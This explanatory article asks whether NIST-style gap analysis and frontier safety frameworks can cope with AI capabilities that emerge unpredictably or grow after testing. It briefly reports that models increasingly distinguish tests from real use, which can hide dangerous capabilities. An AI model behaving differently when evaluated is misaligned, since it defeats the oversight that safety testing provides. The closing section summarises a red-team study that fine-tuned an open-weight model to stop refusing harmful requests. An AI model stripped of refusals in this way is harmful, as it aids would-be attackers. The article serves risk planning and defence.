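# Can gap analysis against a target risk posture handle capabilities that emerge unpredictably?

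## What is gap analysis against a target risk posture, and what does it assume?

Gap analysis is a planning method in which an organisation describes its current state and its desired state, compares the two and plans the work that would remove the difference. Managers use it for staffing, finance, quality control and computer security. When the subject is risk, the desired state is a target risk posture, the set of risk-management outcomes the organisation wants to achieve.

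The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards agency, recommends gap analysis for artificial intelligence (AI), and companies that build the most advanced AI models use a version of it in their safety policies. The method suits hazards that are stable or change slowly enough for people to anticipate, and AI may not be one of them. Researchers have reported emergent capabilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and they disagree about how predictable these were. Some conclude that a fixed target gives false assurance, while others find progress steady enough to plan for, provided the plan includes a margin for error.

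A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time, and developers build chatbots and software agents on top of it. Training gives the model its abilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter training on narrower data that a developer or customer uses to change what the model does well or how it behaves. Scale means the amount of computing, data and internal numbers that go into a model. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's abilities less likely to lead to harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a check on who the user is, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model.

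### The method in NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It divides the work into four functions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "govern" covers policies, accountability and resources, "map" supplies the context, "measure" covers the assessment and monitoring of risk, and "manage" means ranking risks and treating them. Each function contains categories of action, and each category contains subcategories, which are the outcomes of those actions. For example, one subcategory under "measure" is that someone monitors how an AI system behaves while it is in use.

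Gap analysis compares two profiles, which NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) defines in terms of outcomes. The Current Profile describes how an organisation manages AI now, and the related risks, in terms of the outcomes it is getting. The Target Profile describes the outcomes it needs to meet its goals. Comparing the two "likely reveals gaps". The organisation then writes an action plan to achieve the missing outcomes and decides which gaps to address first, based on its own needs and risk processes. NIST adds that the exercise helps estimate the staff and money the work will take.

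NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so CSET wrote one. CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* requires users to state whether a profile is current or target, name the people with authority to accept a risk, set criteria for entering and leaving each decision point in the system's life, and give each subcategory a priority. In an illustrative table for the operator of an AI system, monitoring the system in use gets a high priority, testing it under conditions similar to deployment gets a medium one, and meeting the requirements for evaluations that involve human subjects gets a low one. At the end of the template, users should either fix a schedule for updating the profile or specify which test results trigger an update. A schedule is easier to keep, but the choice matters a good deal for unpredictable capabilities because only a trigger responds to changes in the technology.

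The vocabulary comes from NIST's earlier work on cybersecurity. The preliminary cybersecurity framework, which NIST put out for comment before finishing the first version in February 2014, already had a "Core" of activities, a "Profile" and "Implementation Tiers". Power Magazine, reporting on that first version, explained the profiles as a way for a company to progress from its current level of security to an improved state that meets its business needs. NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018) refined the text, and its Step 6 set out the sequence that the AI framework later repeated: compare the profiles, determine the gaps, write a prioritised plan, and find the funding and workforce. The word "posture" also comes from the cybersecurity work. In a guide to the current version, Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST defines an organisation's profile as a description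 of its "current and/or target cybersecurity posture".

That guide also treats gap analysis as a repeated process. NIST describes five steps, in which the organisation carries out its action plan and then refines the Target Profile for the next assessment. A team that writes a target once and files it away is misusing the method. But the target changes only once per round, so if a round takes a year and the hazard changes every three months, the target will be out of date most of the time. Much of the disagreement about planning for AI is about how quickly hazards change compared with how often targets are revised.

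NIST has kept building on the method. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the cybersecurity framework to AI. The following summer, it released a draft guide on using AI to help with both the analysis and the profiles (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*).

The AI framework is under revision, but its 2023 definitions stand for now. The only publicly stated instruction for the revision, in the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, is for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not change the method of profiles. No draft of the new text seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The latest addition listed on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on critical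 infrastructure, such as power and water. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the topic page under which the agency now files its AI work, still linked to the framework and the concept note after an update in September 2026. Practitioners also still use the 2023 text. In November, Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched a catalogue of AI controls against 72 items from it.

### A worked example

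Suppose a company is about to offer a language model to the public and rates its own practices for each risk from 0 to 4. A 0 means that nobody handles the risk, 1 that staff handle it case by case, 2 that a written procedure exists, 3 that staff have tested the procedure, and 4 that outsiders have tested it as well. NIST doesn't require scores, but many teams find them convenient.

| Risk | Current score | Target score | Action |
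|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | 2 | 4 | Improve the filter on dangerous biology requests, then pay outside biologists to try to get past it |
| The model helps someone break into computer systems | 1 | 3 | Write a procedure for spotting and suspending abusive accounts, then test it with staged attacks |
| The model reveals personal data | 2 | 3 | Try to extract personal data from the model before each release |

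Biology and computer intrusion both have a gap of two points, so the team cannot rank them by gap size alone. It puts biology first because the worst outcome there is far more serious. It expects the biology work to take four months, after which the same staff will need another five for intrusion. A different group can run the data tests, which take one month, at the same time. The plan therefore takes nine months, and it includes a person responsible for each row and a budget the company can check.

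That is a real gain over having no plan. But the scores all measure the company's practices, and no column records how good the model is at biology or at breaking into computers. The team had some level of ability in mind when it decided that a 3 would be enough for intrusion. It made that judgement once, while filling in the third column, and the table doesn't record that level.

### A target that moves with the model

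Frontier safety frameworks make that hidden judgement public. Each is an AI developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its most advanced models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has such a policy. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

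The developer usually makes a conditional promise. It names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. It then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. If the model tests at or above the threshold, the developer must have those safeguards in place before taking a further step, typically releasing the model.

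A little notation shows how this differs from the table. Let *S* be the level of the company's safeguards, *c* the capability of its best model, and *T* the level of safeguards required. The gap is

*G* = *T* − *S*.

In the table, *T* is a fixed number for each risk, so the gap shrinks as the team works and stays closed once the work is finished. In a frontier safety framework, *T* depends on *c*. Suppose a developer requires a safeguard level of 2 below the threshold and 4 at or above it, and its safeguards are at 2. The gap is 2 − 2 = 0 while the model is below the threshold. When a new model crosses the threshold, the gap becomes 4 − 2 = 2, even though the safeguards haven't weakened. To avoid this gap, the developer has to raise *S* to 4 before *c* reaches the threshold, so it needs some idea of when that will happen.

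The notation also makes crossing a threshold look more definite than it is. The most dangerous rating in OpenAI's framework is "critical", and in August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI. That doubt reflects the limits of the tests as much as the capabilities of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. In these cases developers cautiously acted on doubt, but they did not know the value of *c*.

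The analogy between the two kinds of document is loose in places. A NIST profile describes an organisation's practices, while a capability threshold describes a model. A company can decide to adopt a practice, but it influences a model's abilities only indirectly, through choices about data, scale and training, and then has to test the model to find out what it can do. The threshold is also not a target in NIST's sense, because reaching it is not an achievement in risk management. The nearer equivalent of a Target Profile is the set of safeguards that the threshold calls for, and the equivalent of a Current Profile is what the model can do and what protections surround it today. CSET's template comes close to this pairing, since its current profile covers both the risk state of the system and the measures already in place. The two kinds of document also differ in how firmly they bind. A NIST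 user may rank a gap last and leave it open for years, whereas a developer with a frontier safety framework has said in advance what it will do.

In both approaches, someone writes down a desired state, measures the present one, and relies on having time to close the gap. For testing the planning logic, this shared structure matters more than the approaches' differences.

### Four assumptions and three kinds of surprise

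The logic works if four things hold.

1. Somebody has listed the relevant danger. A gap can appear only in a row that exists.
2. The organisation can measure the present state. For a NIST profile this mostly means an honest look at its own practices. For a frontier safety framework it means finding out what a model can do, which is harder.
3. The organisation can close the gap before harm occurs. The nine-month plan above is a good one only if nothing terrible can happen in month six.
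4. The target stays adequate while the work is done. Safeguards that were sufficient for the model the team had in mind must also be sufficient for the model it has when the work ends.

In late November 2026, NIST was still collecting public comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which suggests that the best way to measure uplift is not settled. Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system's help, and thresholds for biological weapons commonly depend on it. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

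In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that formal systems of a certain strength always leave some true statements unprovable. The agency presented the new proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof counts against treating any fixed set of protections as finished, but it is compatible with repeated gap analysis if the analysis can be repeated fast enough.

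NIST had already given a similar warning in the 2023 framework, which noted that the data behind AI systems can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", in ways that affect how the systems work. However, the framework does not explain how a profile should allow for surprises.

Surprises come in three kinds, and each undermines a different part of the logic of gap analysis. One is early arrival, when a listed capability appears sooner than the plan allowed for. In the worked example, a new model might become good at breaking into computer systems at the end of month six, when the work on abusive accounts still has three months to run. The team named the right danger, and may have measured its practices correctly and set a sensible target, but the third assumption fails because the team cannot close the gap in time.

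Change after testing means that a model gains ability after its tests, through further training, new tools or more computing power. This weakens the second assumption, because a measurement that was accurate on the day may no longer describe the model. It also weakens the fourth, because a target chosen to suit the tested model may be too low for the improved one. Suppose the company's model fails every intrusion test in March, and in May a customer connects it to software that lets it run programs and retry its mistakes. The table would be the same in both months, even though the model might now pass some of those tests.

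An unlisted capability is a dangerous ability for which the plan has no threshold, test or safeguard. It violates the first assumption, and the other three then cannot apply, because the team cannot measure, schedule or set a target for a capability missing from its table. If the invented company's model turned out to be unusually good at persuading lonely users to hand over their savings, the table would show no gap. More staff or a faster schedule would help when a capability arrives early, and repeated testing would help when one changes after testing, but neither would add the missing row unless somebody was also looking for dangers outside the list.

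One event can belong to more than one kind. If a customer fine-tunes a tested model until it can plan a break-in, that is a change after testing. It is also an early arrival if the company did not expect that ability until next year.

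## Do capabilities appear without warning as models grow?

Developers can try to forecast when a model will cross a threshold by testing a series of smaller models and extrapolating their scores to the larger model they want to train next. This works very well for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the model's internal numbers), loss falls along a curve so regular that researchers call it a scaling law.

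A risk plan deals with particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer, and a model's low loss doesn't show which of these it has. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such abilities can be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the two patterns. Its simplest example of a sudden jump is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters scored below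 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Loss is an average over a wide range of text, and very little of that text involves addition, so a model can go from failing at addition to doing it well while its loss barely changes. They warned that a harmful ability could appear in the same way, with no trace in smaller models. They also pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. Gap analysis can miss a capability that isn't on its list, whether that capability appears suddenly or gradually.

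*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, a definition that much later work uses. Scores stay at chance level up to some model size and then climb well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would predict continued failure. The paper lists dozens of these abilities and the scale at which each appeared. It measures training compute as the number of arithmetic operations.

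| Ability | Model | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei's fuller list, to which the later survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refers its readers, runs to 137 abilities.

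GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the test in the last row of the table, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model at the same scale. Google's PaLM then passed the test with much the same design and far more computing. The people who knew GPT-3 best had a reasonable explanation for its failure, but a planner who relied on it might have left the ability out of the plan.

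Wei and colleagues did not think the scale at which an ability appears is fixed. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion, and they expected better data to make abilities appear in smaller models. Technique also matters, since training LaMDA to write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. A rule that requires new safeguards at a certain model size would therefore be a poor substitute for testing what each model can do.

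### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the jumps they reported might be gradual improvement that looked sudden because the tests gave credit only for perfect answers. On six tasks they checked, the models' loss on the correct answers improved with size even while scores stayed near chance. They judged that strict scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because abilities also jumped on tasks where the model only had to pick from a few options.

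Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, took the doubt much further. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *n* tokens. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of a perfect answer is

*P* = *pⁿ*.

As models grow, *p* can rise smoothly while *P* stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. The same arithmetic applies to any task that needs many steps in a row. For 32 steps it gives:

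| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Going from 80% to 90% per step is the largest improvement in the left-hand column, but it barely changes the right-hand column. Going from 95% to 99% takes the model from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with 90% reliability per step would fail every attempt in about half of all 20-attempt tests, and score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that, in general, a test cannot detect a success rate much smaller than one divided by the number of questions.

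The researchers tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored only exact answers as correct, accuracy on the longer problems showed the familiar jump as models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept exact scoring but added many more questions, even the smaller models scored above chance.

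They also checked the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit or none for a multiple-choice answer. For LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which grades the probability a model puts on each option, and the jumps they examined disappeared. They could also create jumps. A family of small image models improved steadily at reconstructing pictures, but when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a strict cutoff, the ability seemed to appear all at once.

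Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they expressly declined to say that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their paper is often cited as proof that emergence is an illusion, which overstates their claim.

The argument is less reassuring for planning than it looks, because harm often depends on completing a whole chain of steps. A would-be intruder who completes 31 of 32 necessary steps has not got in, so the right-hand column of the table is the one that matters, and changing the scoring rule will not delay the point at which its values rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the same objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, arguing that in many settings that matter for policy, the quantity of interest may itself be discontinuous.

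A smooth underlying measure may give warning, but only to a developer that chose it and tracked it beforehand. The developer must break the dangerous task into steps, decide how to score each one and record the results over several generations of models. If the success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, the developer can calculate how often a model at 99% would complete the whole task. A developer that recorded only completed break-ins would see at most one success in 20 attempts, then about four, then 14 or 15. Someone could find the smooth curve afterwards, but the plan would already be late.

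The formula also assumes that a single mistake ruins the attempt. If a model that is 90% reliable at each step notices each failed step and retries it once with the same odds, its reliability per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps then rises from 3% to 72%, even though it is no more likely to succeed on any single try.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump, because some jumps remain under graded scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the right option, and by Brier score. All three measures stayed flat until the model's loss dropped below a certain level, then improved. Snell and colleagues also saw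 emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored models by probability.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of a small model's output during a single training run, including vocabulary and word length, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. (A transformer is the standard design for language models.) These changes are harder to attribute to a scoring rule, though a small model reorganising its vocabulary is very different from a large one acquiring a dangerous skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of sudden change but not others, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

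Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps, and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may be better explained as artefacts of measurement. It points out that if researchers test only five models spread over many orders of magnitude in scale, smooth progress can look like a sudden jump. It adds that a jump across many tasks at once would be the hardest kind to manage.

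Steady progress in general abilities can reassure a developer planning its overall safety budget. But a gap analysis lists specific abilities in separate rows, and one of those abilities can still emerge unexpectedly.

### The luck of the training run

Both sides of the argument usually plot one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied hundreds instead of one. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Runs can be identical except for their seeds.

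The first experiments used small transformers trained from scratch to count or to add. At each model size, the researchers trained 250 counting models and 200 addition models, each from a different seed. They then tested the models on longer problems than any in training. For example, they trained the addition models on lengths of up to 35 and tested them at length 40. A model can pass that test reliably only if it has learned a general procedure.

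At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others generalising poorly. Charts that followed a single seed across all the sizes could take almost any shape. With the same data and settings, some seeds showed steady improvement and others a sudden breakthrough.

The most common score jumped sharply at a certain model size, but the underlying trend was mostly gradual. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the problems right rose bit by bit, and so did the average score among those runs. The one true discontinuity came at three layers, when successful runs abruptly appeared. No model with fewer layers could learn the general procedure. Most runs didn't succeed until well past that point, so someone training one model per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

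Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact scoring had created the two clusters. They replaced it with a continuous error measure, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, and the clusters remained.

A second set of experiments used real language models. Training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

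When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model did so consistently with only 10%. The smaller model's runs still split when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and the split was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). But the distribution of loss on ordinary training text across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer could not have used that loss to tell which cluster a run belonged to.

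Chance variation between training runs can mislead a planner. Suppose that 20% of runs at one model size acquire an ability, and 80% do at the next size up. A developer that trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a threshold between the two sizes. It has a 16% chance of two failures, a 16% chance of two successes, and a 4% chance that the larger model fails where the smaller one succeeded. The underlying odds are the same in all four cases, and the developer could learn them only by repeating the runs at each size.

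A single training run still gives valid information about the model it produced. If a good enough test finds that the model lacks the ability, the developer can release it on that basis. But the result doesn't show that other models of the same size will lack the ability too. In the same example, if five companies each train one model at the smaller size, there is a 67% chance that at least one of those models will have the ability.

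These results may not carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones. The counting and addition models were tiny and learned a single task. The researchers reset only the top of the Qwen model, so those runs shared nearly all their parameters and are weaker evidence than 80 independent runs would be. Much of the split also concerned whether a model had learned to answer in the right format, which is a modest ability. Frontier developers put their models through many further stages of training, which might make up for an unlucky run or might add more luck. Finding out would take many full training runs at frontier scale, which nobody is likely to pay for. The experiments do establish that odds that change gradually with size can produce results that look sudden, and that a planner with one run per size cannot distinguish this from a truly sudden change.

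### How often task scores follow a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, to see how often performance followed a simple formula based on the model's loss. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. Among the other 28, larger models did worse on some tasks and improved and then declined on others, while on the rest the scores were noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

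Small experimental choices could change the results. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, and for one task, switching from general web text to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one research group's set-up but followed a clean trend in another's. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and accepted that better techniques might fix much of this. They advise checking that a trend exists for a given task before relying on it. That is a problem for dangerous abilities, because a developer would want the forecast before there is much of a trend to check.

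Later work has made capabilities somewhat easier to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that well-chosen scoring reduces irregular scaling without eliminating it. It also highlights a finding that loss tracks ability closely as long as the training data stays the same, even when developers change the model's size or design. That condition is hard to meet for companies that keep changing their data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

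An average error of 2% across tasks on public benchmarks (standard tests) may not be enough for a safety plan, where one badly wrong forecast matters more than 65 good ones. The tasks may also be too easy to settle the question. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Those tasks are closer to the skills that frontier safety frameworks cover.

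### Forecasting from models that still fail

Abilities that no existing model has are the hardest to forecast. When every model scores zero, the scores are equally consistent with a jump next year and a jump in ten years. Researchers have found several ways to get more information from failing models.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning. They took copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at various stages of its training, and fine-tuned each on different amounts of practice material for a task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and more practice material made it appear in weaker ones still. The researchers described this shift with a formula,

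*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of practice examples, *E* is the level of loss at which the ability appears, and *k*, *α* and *C* are numbers fitted to the data. Extending the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the predicted loss was close to the true loss on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), the method could predict an ability using models trained with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to show it. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, it needed models trained with about half the compute of that first model.

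The computing used to train leading models has lately grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate, a factor of four in computing gives about ten months' notice, and a factor of two gives about five. Better algorithms shorten both periods because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues give, the notice falls to about six months and three months, both less than the nine months that the plan in the worked example needed.

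Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder target, a set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check that forecast, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large. They acknowledged that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, and that a fourfold lead is far short of the thousandfold lead OpenAI had shown for abilities already visible in small models.

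van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to extend the range in November 2026. They give a weak model part of the worked solution to each problem and see how much help it needs. A model that scores zero unaided may score 10% with half the solution in front of it, and a slightly better model may score 20%. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so the failing models now produce a trend. The researchers fit one surface to all the results:

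*accuracy* = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) · σ(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)).

*C* is the model's scale, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. *F* is the floor score for failing models, *A* is the ceiling, *L* is the lower end of the S-curve, and the *β* terms set the curve's position and slope. The formula treats extra help as a substitute for extra scale. To forecast a large model's unaided score, the researchers enter its scale and set *H* to zero.

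On GSM8K, they predicted a model's score from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. The model scored 25.9%. One version of the method came within 3 percentage points of that, while the standard approach was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the standard approach predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

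These forecasts are much better than a planner could have had a year earlier. They depended on repeated runs, as the work on random seeds would suggest. In one set of forecasts, the average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most of the smaller model sizes, compared with 10.2 points with the original single seed at each size.

Applying the method to dangerous abilities is a practical problem because it requires verified solutions with clear reasoning, and a verified solution to a weapons development task would itself be dangerous. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety evaluations, but they consider that a worthwhile next step. For long tasks such as a computer intrusion, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model complete the rest.

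A third approach is to examine the model's internals during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. An internal component that attends to the previous token forms first, and its appearance can serve as an alarm. In 30 small models that differed only in their seeds, the alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and applied it to fresh runs with two new set-ups. The forecast interval contained the actual time of emergence in 10 of 10 runs with one set-up and 9 of 10 with the other.

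Howe also designed a test that broke the rule. In an artificial language that rewarded the early component for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Combining it with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. The approach depends on knowing which internal component to watch for. For a skill like planning a break-in, someone would have to discover that first, and even then the warning would come in the middle of a training run, with perhaps only days or weeks left to prepare.

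### What researchers still dispute

The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some definitions require a capability to appear suddenly or unpredictably, while others require only that it appear as models grow, without anyone having designed it in. Under the second definition, a predictable ability can be emergent, so two researchers can look at the same chart and disagree about whether it shows emergence. A planner cares whether anyone could have predicted the ability, which depends on what they were measuring at the time.

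The substantive dispute was still open in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published the second report. They accept that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. As an example, they note that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and they cannot yet tell whether new methods will make the leaps easier to forecast. The hinted forecasts and Howe's alarms came later that year and support the optimists, but only for harmless abilities with known answers or known precursors.

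Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers poorly understand how benchmark performance relates to real-world performance. A developer might predict next year's score on a biology exam to the nearest point and still not know how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

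## Can a model become more dangerous after it has been tested?

After a safety test, the developer may train the model further, and others may fine-tune it or give it better tools or more computing power. None of these changes requires repeating pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Bengio and colleagues report that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training.

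Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They asked how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. If a technique lifts a model trained with compute *C* to a score that would otherwise take compute *C*′, the compute-equivalent gain is

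*CEG* = *C*′ / *C*.

For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The extra training took about 0.1% of the original compute. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a fivefold gain on a task equals about a year of growth, and a twentyfold gain nearly two years.

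These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well. Many gains are also narrow. For example, one method was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions but made no difference on many other language tests.

### Further training by the developer

The largest change since 2023 is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. On a graduate-level science test and two sets of mathematics problems, reasoning training improved scores roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

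Post-training, which covers all training after pre-training, also took little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found that tripling post-training compute could help at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training made up only about 1% of the total, tripling it added about 2%, so a rule that required new tests after a large increase in total training compute would have missed the change.

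A more recent paper, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), measures what post-training adds to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. It compares two model families before and after post-training on a set of real software repairs. When a repair failed its test, one model made a valid second edit 32% of the time before post-training and 64% after, and the other went from 28% to 57%. The before and after versions ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference. Still, recovering from mistakes matters a great deal on long tasks, as the 32-step example showed.

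The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its V4 models much more training as coding agents between the preview and the final release, which used comparable base models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that the previews did about as well in an ordinary chat as in a coding-agent environment, while the final versions did clearly better as agents. A developer that had tested only the preview would have had outdated results by the final release.

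### Fine-tuning by other people

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (its parameters) anyone can download, in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology or computer intrusion. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below "High", the threshold for serious concern in its safety framework.

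Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model gained skill and partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused. The released version had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have revealed little about what the weights could do. Still, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point.

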